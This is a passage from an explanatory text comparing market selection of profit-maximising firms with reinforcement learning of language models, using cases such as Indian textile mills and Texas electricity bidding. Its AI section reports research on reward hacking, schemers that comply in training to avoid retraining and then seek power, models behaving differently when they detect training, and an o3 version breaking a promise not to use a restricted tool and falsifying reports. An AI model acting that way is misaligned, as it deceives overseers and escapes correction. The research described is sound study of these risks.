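After 50 years, the more profitable firm holds only about 71 per cent of the two firms' combined capital. Its share takes about 120 years to reach 90 per cent and about 250 to reach 99, and few industries keep the same technology and customers for that long. Over the first 50 years, selection raises the average return on the combined capital from 9 per cent to about 9.4 per cent.

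Suppose that a third rule would return 12 per cent, but nobody has tried it. However long the two firms compete, the average return will never exceed 10 per cent. An economist who predicted that competition would lead firms to the 12 per cent rule, because it is optimal, would always be wrong. Alchian himself said that the market selects from the actions people have tried, "not from some set of perfect actions".

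The more profitable firm might not grow faster. If it earns 10 per cent a year and its owner withdraws a quarter of the profits, it grows by 7.5 per cent a year and loses ground to a firm that earns 8 per cent and reinvests everything.

Sidney Winter (1964) added that selection can work only on behaviour that lasts. If a firm profits by following one rule and then abandons it, the firm's growth puts more capital into whatever it does next. Successful rules therefore have to persist within firms, and they spread faster if other firms can copy them. Winter and Richard Nelson later built a model in which firms that maximise profit come to dominate the market. As Blume and Easley note, the model keeps prices fixed and gives every firm the same technology. In a real market, growing firms change the prices that everyone faces, and a different rule may then become the most profitable. Blume and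 Easley showed in an earlier paper that such a market may never stabilise, and that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

Outside investors could speed up selection by moving their money to the 10 per cent firm at once. If investors have accurate expectations, firms that don't maximise profit will never raise capital. But this only moves the assumption of rationality from managers to investors, and leaves open whether selection produces rational investors.

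Selection can also eliminate firms that maximise expected profit, because doing so can require ruinous risks. Suppose that every year a firm can put money into a venture that is equally likely to triple it or lose it all. Each 1 invested returns 1.50 on average, so a firm that wants the highest expected wealth invests everything each year. Its chance of lasting ten years is 1 in 1,024. A firm that invests a quarter of its capital each year and keeps the rest in cash grows by 12.5 per cent over one good year and one bad one, and it never loses everything. Blume and Easley report a more general result by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner, who found that the policies with the best chance of long-run survival do not maximise expected profit.

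Edith Penrose (1952) objected to the whole comparison with biology. According to Levallois's *Why were biological analogies in economics "a bad thing"?*, she thought it left out human intentions, such as the businessman's search for profit, which any theory of the firm must include. Animals compete because they produce more young than their surroundings can feed, whereas people start firms because they hope to make money, so an economist who drops the profit motive needs another reason for firms to compete. Penrose also doubted that economists could know which firms the market would favour when businessmen, who could get rich from that knowledge, did not have it. Alchian could reply that an economist need only know the direction of an effect, such as that higher wages favour firms with more machines, which is much less than a manager needs to know to run a factory.

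### Random shoppers

Some standard predictions hold without maximisers or selection. Gary Becker (1962) showed this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* with consumers who choose at random from what they can afford. Suppose many households each have 100 to spend on bread and other goods, all of which cost 1 a unit. Each household spends all its money but divides it at random between bread and the other goods. Households buy anywhere from almost no bread to almost 100 units, and the average is 50.

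If the price of bread doubles, nobody can afford more than 50 units and the average falls to 25, partly because the households are poorer. If each household also receives another 50 in income, just enough to buy the old average basket at the new prices, it can buy at most 75 units of bread, and the average is 37.5, still below 50. Households that choose at random therefore obey the law of demand on average, buying less of a good when its price rises.

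A household maximising suitable tastes would always spend exactly half its money on bread. Households choosing at random would buy the same amount on average, so the two kinds could be distinguished by their individual purchases but not by total sales. If the price of bread doubled and the random households chose again, with no extra income to compensate, a quarter of them would buy more bread than before. A market's response to prices in the expected direction is therefore weak evidence that anyone in it is maximising.

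### The Indian textile mills

*Does Management Matter?* (Bloom et al., 2013) tested whether firms facing competition were still missing any large profits. The experiment took place in 20 plants belonging to 17 textile firms near Mumbai. Consultants spent a month diagnosing problems in every plant. They then spent four more months in 14 randomly chosen plants, helping managers introduce 38 practices standard in well-run factories elsewhere, such as recording defects, maintaining looms on a schedule and tracking the yarn in the storeroom. The other six plants received only the diagnosis.

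Productivity in the 14 plants rose by about 17 per cent in the first year relative to the other six, and defects fell by about 40 per cent. Profit rose by an estimated $300,000 or so per plant per year, more than the consulting would have cost at market rates. If the firms had already been maximising profit, free advice on such ordinary matters should have changed very little.

The owners mostly wanted profit but were wrong about how to make it. Some had never heard of the practices. Others had, but thought their quality was already as good as their neighbours' and that recording defects wouldn't pay. A forecaster who assumed profit maximisation would have had the right goal but misjudged what the owners believed.

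Competition was too weak to remove the badly run firms. High tariffs kept out foreign cloth, and new firms needed a lot of money to enter. Well-run firms also grew slowly, because owners feared theft and trusted only relatives with senior jobs. The number of men in the owner's family predicted a firm's size better than the quality of its management did.

About nine years after the experiment began, some of the same researchers returned and found that the treated plants had dropped roughly half of the practices they had adopted, often after a manager left. The practices had spread to other plants in the same firms, but hardly at all to other firms. This fits Winter's objection well, since firms may neither keep nor copy even a profitable rule. But the sample was small and most of the firms the researchers approached did not take part, so the gain may not be the same size in the rest of the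 industry.

### Why training on a goal need not instil it

Developers of language models select behaviour much more deliberately. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task and a *grader* (a program or another model) scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, or *weights*, to make similar attempts more likely if the score was high. Researchers call the score the *reward*, and commonly describe the trained model as an agent whose goal is to maximise it.

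Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call this the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption" and argue that it is never strictly true in practice. They divide the gap between a trained model and a perfect one into three parts:

total shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimisation error.

Approximation error arises because no model of limited size can represent the perfect policy, estimation error because developers train on a limited sample of situations, and optimisation error because the algorithm stops before it finds the best weights. None of these errors can be negative, so the model satisfies its objective only if all three are zero.

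This shows that trained models are imperfect maximisers, but a model that falls 1 per cent short of the maximum may still be easy to predict as if it reached it. Estimation error is more serious for a forecaster, because it can stay hidden until conditions change. *AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small network to find cheese in a maze, always placing the cheese near the top right. When they put it elsewhere, the network went past it to the top-right corner. Both "get the cheese" and "go to the top right, then get the cheese" had earned full marks in training.

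The AI researcher Alex Turner makes the more basic objection that reward changes a system's weights whether or not the system thinks about reward. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude, by gradual steps, to rewrite its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. Turner argues that developers usually see a model exploiting a badly specified task, for example by writing code that contains the answers to the tests. A model might do this without caring about the reward itself.

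Turner has nevertheless become less sceptical since he first made the argument in 2022. He had assumed that a system would form its goals before it had a concept of reward, as people come to value their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system. But language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. Some may already produce reasoning about how to get reward, which reinforcement learning can then strengthen.

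Training also resembles the market with no 12 per cent rule, because it can reinforce only what a model tries. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to use solutions it could already produce, rather than teaching it new strategies. If so, a forecaster needs to know both the training objective and how the model tended to behave before reinforcement learning.

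Training can also change behaviour that nobody was scoring. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its earnings in a repeated game against a partner who cooperated, and the model learned to betray the partner. It then behaved more selfishly on unrelated tasks, including one about dividing money.

### Rival goals for managers and for models

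Economists who doubted that managers maximised profit suggested other things they might maximise. William Baumol (1959) proposed sales revenue, subject to a minimum profit that would satisfy shareholders. Robin Marris (1964) proposed growth, and Oliver Williamson (1964) thought managers would give up some profit for larger staffs and more comfortable offices. These proposals are useful only where they lead to different predictions.

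In Baumol's model, where a firm maximises revenue subject to a minimum profit, a flat fee can raise the firm's price even though it wouldn't change a profit-maximiser's. Suppose a firm has the demand line P = 100 − Q and a unit cost of 20, and its manager wants the highest possible revenue but must report a profit of at least 1,500. Revenue is highest at a price of 50, where the firm sells 50 units and makes a profit of exactly 1,500. If the government introduces a flat licence fee of 100 a year, the firm must earn 1,600 before the fee, which it can do only by raising its price to 60. A profit-maximiser would charge 60 with or without the fee, because the fee doesn't depend on how much the firm sells.

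Kokotajlo provides a similar list of candidate goals for AI in a forecast accompanying *AI 2027*, a scenario about rapid AI progress. The forecast concerns Agent-3, an imagined system that can do the work of an AI research engineer. Kokotajlo and his colleagues Thomas Larsen and Eli Lifland each estimated how likely each goal was to feature prominently in a true account of Agent-3's behaviour. The probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent because several goals can feature prominently at once.

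| Candidate goal for the AI | Rough counterpart in a firm | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its written instructions | The mission statement | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| What its developers intended | What the owners want | 15% | 30% | 40% |
| A distorted version of either | A mission reinterpreted to suit the business | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Reward | The figure that sets the manager's bonus | 50% | 5% | 20% |
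| Things that went along with reward in training, such as gaining resources | Sales or growth | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else | Prestige, or a quiet life | 50% | 90% | 50% |

These are guesses, and the forecasters say they are extremely uncertain. Their estimates for reward differ by a factor of ten, even though all three were considering the same training process.

They agreed more closely about combinations, each giving a probability of at least 80 per cent to an "if-else compromise", in which the system pursues one goal in some circumstances and another elsewhere. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, a company maximises profit in ordinary times but would switch to disaster relief if people were begging for help at its gates. An observer who had seen it only in ordinary times would think it pursued only profit. In another, a company with a humanitarian mission rules out anything that blatantly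 conflicts with the mission, then picks the most profitable remaining option. Baumol's manager is similar, but with a profit requirement in place of the mission.

A goal can also keep its wording while its meaning changes. If developers tell a system to always be honest, but graders favour completed tasks, the system may gradually come to treat misleading but technically true statements as honest. Kokotajlo compares this with a person who still believes in the cause but has "added nuance". A forecaster who relied on the written instructions would then make the wrong prediction, even if the system said it was following them.

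### The behavioural selection model

Kokotajlo's list gives no way to choose among the candidates. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) offers a method based on selection. It treats a model as a collection of "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside the model that influence what it does. A pattern gains influence if it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. To predict which patterns will have influence when people use the model, a forecaster works out what behaviour each would cause in training and how much that behaviour would help the pattern survive.

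Their example is a coding model whose reward is the number of tests its program passes plus a score from another model. Some of the tests contain mistakes. A pattern that aims only at correct programs, as the developers intend, will lose marks on those tests, so it is not the fittest. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that could earn the maximum:

- A *fitness-seeker* wants reward, or something closely tied to keeping its influence, for its own sake.
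- A *schemer* wants something that it can get only later, such as long-term power, and earns reward so that training will not remove it.
- A *kludge* is a bundle of narrower drives, such as passing whatever tests are present and flattering the user, which together happen to earn full marks.

All three behave alike in training, just as the maximiser and the firm that tripled its costs charged the same price before the tax. They may behave very differently afterwards. Mallen and Shlegeris expect a schemer to try to gain power once people are using it, while a kludge may behave much as before. Developers could try to tell them apart with an "honest test", in which they credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful. A pure reward-seeker should accept, but a schemer should refuse, because accepting would probably lead the developers to retrain it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*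 warns that the model may not believe the offer, and that developers who train away every reward-seeker they catch may be left with models whose motivations are harder to detect.

Selection alone doesn't favour one of the three over the others, so Mallen and Shlegeris add priors, their term for anything else that makes a motivation more or less likely. A single goal may be simpler to represent than a large bundle of drives, which counts against kludges. Schemers have to work out why reward is useful to them, and training may favour models that skip this step. But a great many long-term goals would lead to scheming, which counts in favour of schemers. One reader objected that counting goals shows nothing unless one also knows which goals neural networks tend to learn. This is a strong objection, because without that knowledge nobody can turn the count into a probability.

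The variety of training tasks may also matter. A narrow habit helps only on the tasks that produced it, while reasoning about what the grader will reward helps on nearly every task. *Physics of RL* gives a simple mathematical model in which this reasoning comes to dominate once training is diverse enough, even if it is very rare at first.

Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their definition of a motivation is broad enough to describe any behaviour, since one can always say that a system wanted to do exactly what it did in that situation. Defenders of profit maximisation had the same freedom when they appealed to hidden costs, and in both cases the remedy is to name the motivation before seeing the behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris also accept that early accidents of training may matter more than their model allows. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, says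 that the model leaves out AI systems' reflection on their own goals, which may be the main influence, and that AI systems may also pick up motivations from one another, much as people do from their culture.

### Changing what a model thinks its grader wants

The tax distinguished the two firms because it changed cost but not demand. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, attempted something similar with AI. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finished tasks while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty; in the other's, these preferences were swapped. The researchers gave the two parties opposite preferences because, when they had described only one party's wishes, models tended to infer that everyone else wanted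 the same thing.

They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it can't finish the task without the tool. A late version broke the promise 87 per cent of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finished tasks, and 9 per cent if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. The figures for an early version were 40 and 24 per cent. A shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports the same pattern in a test where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

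A forecaster who assumed that the late version wanted to please its grader would have predicted these results much better than one who assumed a fixed preference for honesty or for finishing tasks. Across 14 coding tests, later saved versions also more often followed the grader's supposed taste over that of users or leadership on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Their choices between the tastes of parties other than the grader changed comparatively little.

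The results don't show why the model follows the grader. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both a model that values approval for its own sake (a fitness-seeker) and one that uses approval to protect some other aim (a schemer), so the test can't tell them apart. They also limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. Turner could accept all of these results, because a model can try to satisfy a grader without caring about the number that the training algorithm receives.

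### Where training differs from a market

Some objections to the claim that selection produces maximisers are weaker for training than for markets. An 8 per cent firm may survive in a market for a century, but a training algorithm can compare many attempts and act on small differences in score. The Indian mills lost good practices when managers left, whereas developers can copy a trained model's weights exactly, as often as they like. Winter's requirement that successful behaviour should last is therefore much easier to meet in training.

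Developers also decide what counts as success, which makes training more like breeding plants than like natural selection. A firm has to earn money from customers to stay in business, but a coding model only has to satisfy its grader. If the grader uses a faulty test, the model still gets full marks for passing it, and stronger selection may then take the model further from what the developers wanted.

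Penrose's objection that selection arguments leave out intentions is more serious for training than for markets. Alchian's travellers did not know where the petrol was, but a capable model may be able to detect that it is in training and predict roughly what the grader rewards. It can therefore behave well for reasons that will no longer apply once training ends. Managers can also behave better during an inspection, but their firm must still make money afterwards.

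Most importantly for a forecaster, a firm faces competition for as long as it exists, while developers often stop adjusting a model's weights before the public uses it. A firm that responds badly to a new tax loses money and may have to change, but a model with fixed weights will keep responding badly to a new situation until its developers notice. The difference shrinks if developers keep training models during use. Mallen and Shlegeris advise anyone predicting the motives of such a system to say which moment the prediction is for.

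## Electricity firms bidding in Texas

Economists need figures for a firm's costs and demand to test whether it maximises profit, as Simon pointed out, but they seldom have them. They usually infer the firm's costs from its prices by assuming that it maximises profit, so they can't use the same prices to test that assumption. In the Texas electricity market of the early 2000s, however, researchers could see what each firm bid and estimate its costs separately. *Understanding strategic bidding in multi-unit auctions* (Hortaçsu and Puller, 2008) compared the bids of 35 firms with the bids that would have earned them the most.

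Generating costs are unusually easy to estimate here because the plants that can change their output at short notice mostly burn gas or coal. The cost of generating a little more electricity depends mainly on how efficiently the plant burns fuel and on that day's fuel price, and there are records of both. Hortaçsu and Puller added the costs of maintenance and pollution permits. They counted only plants that were already running, so they didn't have to estimate the cost of starting one up.

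### How the auction worked

Most electricity in Texas was sold under private contracts. The day before delivery, each firm told the grid operator how much it planned to generate in each hour. Supply and demand never matched these plans exactly, because an afternoon might be hotter than expected or a plant might break down, so the operator ran an auction to make up the difference. Only about 2 to 5 per cent of the state's power went through this auction.

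Each firm submitted a schedule showing how much extra power it would generate at each price, and how far it would cut back if the price was low. The operator found the price at which these offers added up to the amount it needed, and paid that price to every firm it called on for extra power.

At a given price, a firm can sell whatever the operator needs minus what the firm's rivals offer at that price. Economists call this amount the firm's *residual demand*. Suppose a firm can generate power at $20 per megawatt-hour and loses 10 megawatts of sales to its rivals for each $1 rise in the price. On a typical evening it can sell Q megawatts at a price of P = 50 − Q/10. Its marginal revenue, 50 − Q/5, equals its marginal cost of 20 when Q is 150, so its profit is highest, at $2,250 an hour, when it sells 150 megawatts at $35. On a hotter evening, when the operator needs 100 megawatts more, its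 profit is highest when it sells 200 megawatts at $40.

The firm doesn't have to forecast the weather, because it can put both offers in the same schedule. Its best schedule for any level of demand is

P = 20 + Q/10.

If the firm asked for higher prices, say P = 20 + Q/2, it would sell only 50 megawatts at $45 on the typical evening and earn $1,250.

A firm's best bid also depends on its contracts. A firm that has promised more power than it planned to generate has to buy the shortfall in the auction, so it wants a low price until it has covered the shortfall and a high price after that. Hortaçsu and Puller couldn't see the contracts, so they inferred each firm's contract position from the point where its bids crossed its marginal cost, since a firm should bid below marginal cost when it is buying and above it when it is selling. This assumes only that firms know whether they are buying or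 selling, and every firm the researchers interviewed said it did. But they built part of the benchmark from the same bids they were testing.

### What the firms earned

Hortaçsu and Puller scored each firm by

(actual profit − profit from not bidding) / (best possible profit − profit from not bidding).

A firm scores 100 per cent if it bids perfectly and zero if it earns the same as it would have without bidding. In the example, not bidding earns nothing, so the firm that asked for too much scores 1,250/2,250, or 56 per cent. Subtracting what the firm would have earned without bidding also removes its income from contracts, whose prices are secret.

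The scores cover 6 pm on weekdays from September 2001 to January 2003. Reliant, a former monopoly utility, earned $3,422 an hour more than it would have earned by not bidding. The most it could have gained was $4,333 an hour, so it scored 79 per cent. No other firm scored above 50 per cent, and the median score was 15 per cent.

| Firm | Possible gain per hour | Actual gain per hour | Score | Best average sales (megawatts) | Actual average sales (megawatts) |
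|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliant | $4,333 | $3,422 | 79% | 507 | 431 |
| Brownsville | $343 | $173 | 50% | 42 | 17 |
| Bryan | $488 | $221 | 45% | 56 | 30 |
| TXU | $3,159 | $1,243 | 39% | 441 | 133 |
| Central Power and Light | $2,407 | $185 | 8% | 352 | 35 |
| Guadalupe | $2,380 | $140 | 6% | 396 | 12 |

Five firms scored zero. Extex Laporte scored −81 per cent because it offered power from expensive plants when it could have met its contracts more cheaply by buying from the auction.

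Hortaçsu and Puller conclude that firms with a lot at stake bid close to the theoretical optimum. Reliant is good evidence for this, but TXU, which owned more generating capacity, captured only 39 per cent of its possible gain. Brownsville and Bryan, which came second and third, were small city-owned utilities. The amount each firm could profitably have sold accounted for only about 15 per cent of the variation in scores.

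Nearly all the firms asked too high a price and sold too little. On one evening in May 2002, Guadalupe offered to produce more power only if the price reached $33, and less only if it fell to $11, although one of its plants could have done either and produced power at a cost of $28. Assuming perfect competition would have made the forecast worse, because competitive firms would have offered power at cost.

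Because the errors went the same way, they didn't cancel out across the market. The operator often had to call on expensive plants while cheaper ones stood idle. Hortaçsu and Puller estimate that these errors and the large firms' use of their market power together raised the cost of generating the auction's electricity by 27 per cent. They had complete data for only 62 evenings, but they attribute about four-fifths of the increase to firms that hardly took part in the auction. A regulator who assumed that every firm maximised profit would have blamed the whole increase on the large firms' market power.

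### Could the firms have known better?

The benchmark uses the rivals' actual bids, which no firm could see when it submitted its own, so a low score might reflect bad luck. To check this, Hortaçsu and Puller tested a simple rule that a firm could have followed at the time. The grid operator published the total of all bids two days afterwards. A firm could therefore take the total from three days earlier, subtract its own bids, and work out its best schedule by assuming that its rivals would bid the same way again.

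This rule would have earned an average of $1,193 an hour, compared with $1,204 with perfect hindsight. TXU would have captured about 97 per cent of its possible gain instead of 39 per cent. The calculation shows that almost any one firm could have earned much more using public information and some arithmetic. It changes one firm's bids at a time, so it doesn't show what would have happened if every firm had adopted the rule.

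Hortaçsu and Puller also considered whether firms were avoiding the trouble of submitting detailed schedules. The auction allowed up to 40 price steps. Reliant used 22 on average, and no other firm that ran its own bidding used more than 13. But TXU earned only 60 per cent of the most it could have earned with just 12 evenly spaced prices. Caution would not explain the steep bids either, because the best schedule is best at every level of demand, so the firm's attitude to risk makes no difference.

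Sioshansi and Oren, in *How Good are Supply Function Equilibrium Models*, tested the theory on bids from 2002 and 2003 and found much the same pattern. The two largest firms bid roughly as the theory predicted, and the smaller ones asked far too high a price. Sioshansi and Oren think the smaller firms were deliberately keeping their power out of the auction.

### The cost of a trading desk

Firms may have had a good reason to stay out. One participant told Hortaçsu and Puller that even a simple bidding operation would cost $3 million to set up and $1 million a year to run, so a firm that sold nearly all its power under contract might sensibly have concentrated on its contracts. To allow for this, they calculated what share of the maximum total profit each firm would have earned if it had made as much as possible on its contracts. The average was 80 per cent, with a range from 41 to 98. These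 figures are upper limits because they assume perfect performance on the contracts, which nobody could observe, so they are not evidence that the firms maximised profit there.

Whether this defence of the theory works depends on whether the cost of a trading desk stays fixed. At $1 million a year, a desk costs $114 an hour. Spreading the set-up cost over five years adds about $68, for a total of roughly $180 an hour. Denton, a city utility, could have gained at most $31 an hour from the auction, so it was right not to set up a desk. Guadalupe missed out on $2,240 an hour, so a desk would have paid for itself even if the firm could have made such gains in only one hour out of ten.

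The fixed-cost defence therefore explains Denton's bidding but not that of Guadalupe or Central Power and Light. Someone could reply that a good trading desk costs far more than $1 million a year, as some desks did. But choosing a figure high enough to explain Guadalupe's bids, only because they were bad, would mean assuming hidden costs again, and hidden costs can make any price look profit-maximising.

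Even where the defence succeeds, it changes the prediction. A forecaster who knew a small firm's costs and assumed that it maximised profit would have expected it to sell a lot of power in the auction, but one who also knew the price of a trading desk might have expected it to sell almost none. Hortaçsu and Puller call the small firms' behaviour "not inconsistent with rational economic behavior", which is a much weaker claim than saying the theory predicted it.

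### Levels of reasoning

Eleven years later, the same two economists and two co-authors proposed a rival model in *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?* (Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues, 2019). They no longer thought the cost of a trading desk could explain the pattern. They studied 12 of the firms and estimated that bidding well instead of staying out would have been worth between $4.3 million and $37.4 million a year to each, if the gains estimated for the evening held all day.

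Their model drops the assumption that firms predict one another correctly. In the earlier example, the best schedule was P = 20 + Q/10 because the firm lost 10 megawatts of sales for each $1 rise in price. If the firm wrongly believed that it would lose only 2 megawatts, it would think the best schedule was P = 20 + Q/2, the steep one that scored 56 per cent. So a firm that tries to maximise profit and calculates correctly can still bid badly if it underestimates how readily its rivals will undercut it.

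To explain where such beliefs come from, Hortaçsu and colleagues used the *cognitive hierarchy* model, which Camerer, Ho and Chong developed in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* to explain how people play games in experiments. In one simple game, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Hortaçsu and colleagues explain in their slides that a player who expects everyone else to pick 100 should pick 67, and a player who expects the others to pick 67 should pick 45. Each further step of reasoning gives a lower number. If everyone reasoned perfectly and expected the same of everyone else, they would all pick 0. Most people stop well before that, and Camerer and colleagues found that an average of 1.5 steps of reasoning fitted many games.

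In the Texas version, a firm at level 0 uses the auction only to settle its contracts and offers the same quantity at any price. A firm at level 1 assumes that all 11 other firms in the model are at level 0, so it expects them not to respond if it raises its price, and it asks too high a price. A firm at level 2 assumes that its rivals are a mixture of levels 0 and 1, so it expects more competition and asks a lower price. Bids differ less with each further level, and those at levels 4 and 5 are almost the same.

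Firms at level 1 and above have the same goal and choice rule as an ordinary profit-maximiser but different beliefs. A level 0 firm differs more, because it doesn't try to make money from the auction.

The researchers used data from 99 auctions between August 2002 and January 2003 to estimate how a firm's probability of being at each level depended on its size. The smallest firm had about a 50 per cent chance of being at level 0 and a 35 per cent chance of being at level 1, while the largest firms were probably at much higher levels.

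Managers' education seemed to matter too. Firms whose power traders had degrees in economics, business or finance tended to be at higher levels. When Hortaçsu and colleagues accounted for this, the estimated effect of size fell by almost four-fifths, which suggests that large firms did better partly because they could hire trained traders. The evidence is thin. It covers only 12 firms, and the researchers had to work out from LinkedIn and similar sources who had probably been in charge. But it fits what they saw on visits to some of the companies in 2004. Large firms had trading floors and several employees with doctorates. Staff at smaller firms knew more about running the plant than about trading, and didn't seem to think in terms of residual demand.

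### The nuclear outage

On 2 October 2002, a large nuclear plant stopped generating for about two months, which took roughly 2,300 megawatts off the grid. Other firms had to run more expensive plants to replace that power, which made it harder for them to undercut one another. A firm that was paying attention to its rivals should therefore have raised its bids. The three largest firms did, but the three smallest didn't, even though they adjusted their bids when their own costs changed.

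Hortaçsu and colleagues also used the outage to compare the two models' predictions. They re-estimated the levels without data from those two months, then used each model to predict each firm's profit in each auction during the outage. The cognitive hierarchy model accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in actual profits, compared with 25 per cent for the best-response model, in which each firm makes the best possible reply to its rivals' actual bids. Using both models raised the figure only to 57 per cent.

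This is the sort of evidence Friedman asked for, a rival theory that predicts better in conditions it was not fitted to. The best-response model even had the advantage of using the rivals' actual bids. But the cognitive hierarchy model also had an advantage, because the researchers had fitted it to the same 12 firms in the months around the outage. They had also chosen their description of level 0 partly because some firms visibly bid that way. A plain habit model, in which each firm keeps capturing the same share of its possible gain as before, might have predicted the results during the outage nearly as well, but the paper doesn't report such a test.

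Hortaçsu and colleagues describe their model as an "as-if" account of how the firms were managed. The trader at a small level-1 firm may not have pictured 11 unthinking rivals, and may just have added a generous margin to cost. We can't tell which from the outage, because neither kind of trader would respond to a change in rivals' costs.

The models also make different predictions about mergers. Economists usually expect a merger between competitors to raise prices and waste by reducing competition. In simulations with the cognitive hierarchy model, a merger between the largest and smallest firms cut the cost of generating extra power by 2.6 per cent, because the large firm's traders took over the small firm's bidding. A merger between the two largest firms raised that cost by 18 per cent. No such merger took place during the study, so these predictions have not been tested.

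### Whether the firms learned

If firms learn quickly from their mistakes, a forecaster could still assume they maximise profit once the market has had time to settle. Hortaçsu and Puller found some support for this, as scores rose by about 3 percentage points every 100 days, or roughly 10 points a year. At that rate, Guadalupe would have needed about seven years to reach Reliant's score.

The later paper, *Does Strategic Ability Affect Efficiency?*, found less change over time. When Hortaçsu and colleagues let the firms' levels vary over time, the levels changed too little to matter. Firms also offered about as much power in the second year of the market as in the first. In the working-paper version, Hortaçsu, Luco and colleagues (2017) estimated that small firms offered 1.5 megawatts more in the second year, an increase too small to distinguish from zero.

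The papers may disagree partly because they cover different periods. The first study began when the market was a month old. The estimates of firms' levels cover only six months of the market's second year, when firms might already have corrected their easiest mistakes. Sioshansi and Oren likewise thought that Calpine, one of the larger firms, asked too high a price in early 2002 because it was still learning. The papers also measured different things, since a firm can raise its share of the possible profit without offering more power.

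Selection was also slow. For four years, most of the 12 firms in the later study could have earned far more from the auction by putting their rivals' published bids into a simple formula, but only one firm had changed owners by 2005.

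## Retail chains that charge the same price everywhere

Most American chains charge almost the same price for a product in all their stores, however rich the customers are and however many competitors are nearby. This is surprising for large supermarket chains, which change thousands of prices a week and run elaborate sales. Most of them have decades of experience, and one might expect them to be good at maximising profit, as the best bidder in Texas, also a large firm, was.

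*Uniform Pricing in US Retail Chains* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2017) compares prices across stores in the same chain, using checkout records from 2006 to 2014. Its main sample covers 1,365 products in 9,415 food stores belonging to 64 chains. In the average chain, customers' income per head was $23,100 at the 10th-percentile store and $41,600 at the 90th. In one typical chain, the price of an orange juice changed often from week to week, but in any given week it was practically the same in a store whose customers earned $13,000 as in one whose customers earned $50,000. A minority of chains divide the country into large zones, often a state or a group of states, and charge a different price in each.

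### What each store should charge

A chain that wants the highest profit from each store should charge more where customers are less sensitive to price. If the elasticity of demand, written here as a negative number η, is the same at every price, the most profitable price satisfies

price / marginal cost = η / (1 + η).

This rearranges the earlier formula for the best profit margin. In the typical chain, η ranged from −2.22 to −2.81 across stores. A store at −2.22 should charge 2.22/1.22, or about 1.82, times marginal cost, and a store at −2.81 should charge 2.81/1.81, or about 1.55, times marginal cost. If a carton of juice costs the chain $2, the best prices are $3.64 and $3.10, so the store with the less sensitive customers should charge about 17 per cent more. The actual price gap between such stores averaged 0.4 per cent.

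Comparing stores in the same chain avoids Simon's objection about unknown costs. If both stores pay the same for the juice, their most profitable prices differ by 17 per cent whatever that cost is. DellaVigna and Gentzkow give some evidence that costs vary little between stores. Wholesale prices make up about three-quarters of a store's costs, and at one large grocer they were unrelated to local income. If wages and rents are higher in rich areas, the gap between the most profitable prices should be even wider.

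To estimate elasticities, DellaVigna and Gentzkow compared each store's weekly sales of a product with its weekly price, allowing for the year and the season. A store might cut a price because local demand has changed, which would distort the estimate, so they used only the part of each price change that also occurred in the chain's stores outside the local area. Chains usually run a sale everywhere at once, so a discount in a Chicago store is unlikely to be a response to demand in Chicago.

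Weekly figures may exaggerate how sensitive customers are to price, because people stock up during a sale and buy less afterwards. DellaVigna and Gentzkow repeated the analysis with quarterly figures and found that prices responded even less to local demand than in their main estimate.

### Between chains and within them

They then tested the formula on all the stores together. A coefficient of 1 would mean that prices differ by as much as the formula implies, and 0 would mean that they don't respond to elasticity at all. Comparing the average prices of different chains gave a coefficient of 0.83, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1. Comparing stores within a chain gave 0.09. So where the formula implies a 10 per cent difference in price, the actual difference is about 8 per cent between two chains but less than 1 per cent between two stores in the same chain.

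Assuming that chains maximise profit therefore works fairly well for predicting which chains are expensive, but very badly for predicting which stores within a chain are expensive, even though the firms and years are the same. A chain seems to choose a general price level that suits its average customer and apply it everywhere.

The result between chains is less certain than the result within chains. It is based on only 64 chains, and other estimation methods gave figures from 0.56 to 1.87. It also depends on the assumption that costs don't differ systematically between chains, but a chain with rich customers may spend more on service and charge more for that reason.

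Even 0.09 is probably too high. The records give the average price customers paid each week, and many sales start midweek. Price-sensitive shoppers buy more during a sale, so the average is lower in their store even if the shelf prices are identical. At the large grocer, pairs of stores in the same area appeared to have nearly identical prices 47.5 per cent of the time. After DellaVigna and Gentzkow corrected for this effect and for discount coupons, the figure was 81.4 per cent.

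Takeovers provide a cleaner test, because a store gets a new owner but keeps its customers and competitors. DellaVigna and Gentzkow found 114 stores that moved from one chain to another. These stores followed their old chain's prices until the takeover and their new chain's prices afterwards. If each store's prices had been right for its neighbourhood, the new owner would have had little reason to change them.

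DellaVigna and Gentzkow estimate that the median chain could earn an extra $16.1 million a year, or 1.6 per cent of revenue, by setting the best price in each store. This figure depends on their model of demand, which treats each product separately and leaves out competitors' reactions.

### Would a profit-maximiser charge one price?

The chains may have good reasons for giving up this money, and some proposed reasons would make uniform pricing consistent with maximising profit. DellaVigna and Gentzkow asked managers and consultants about the practice.

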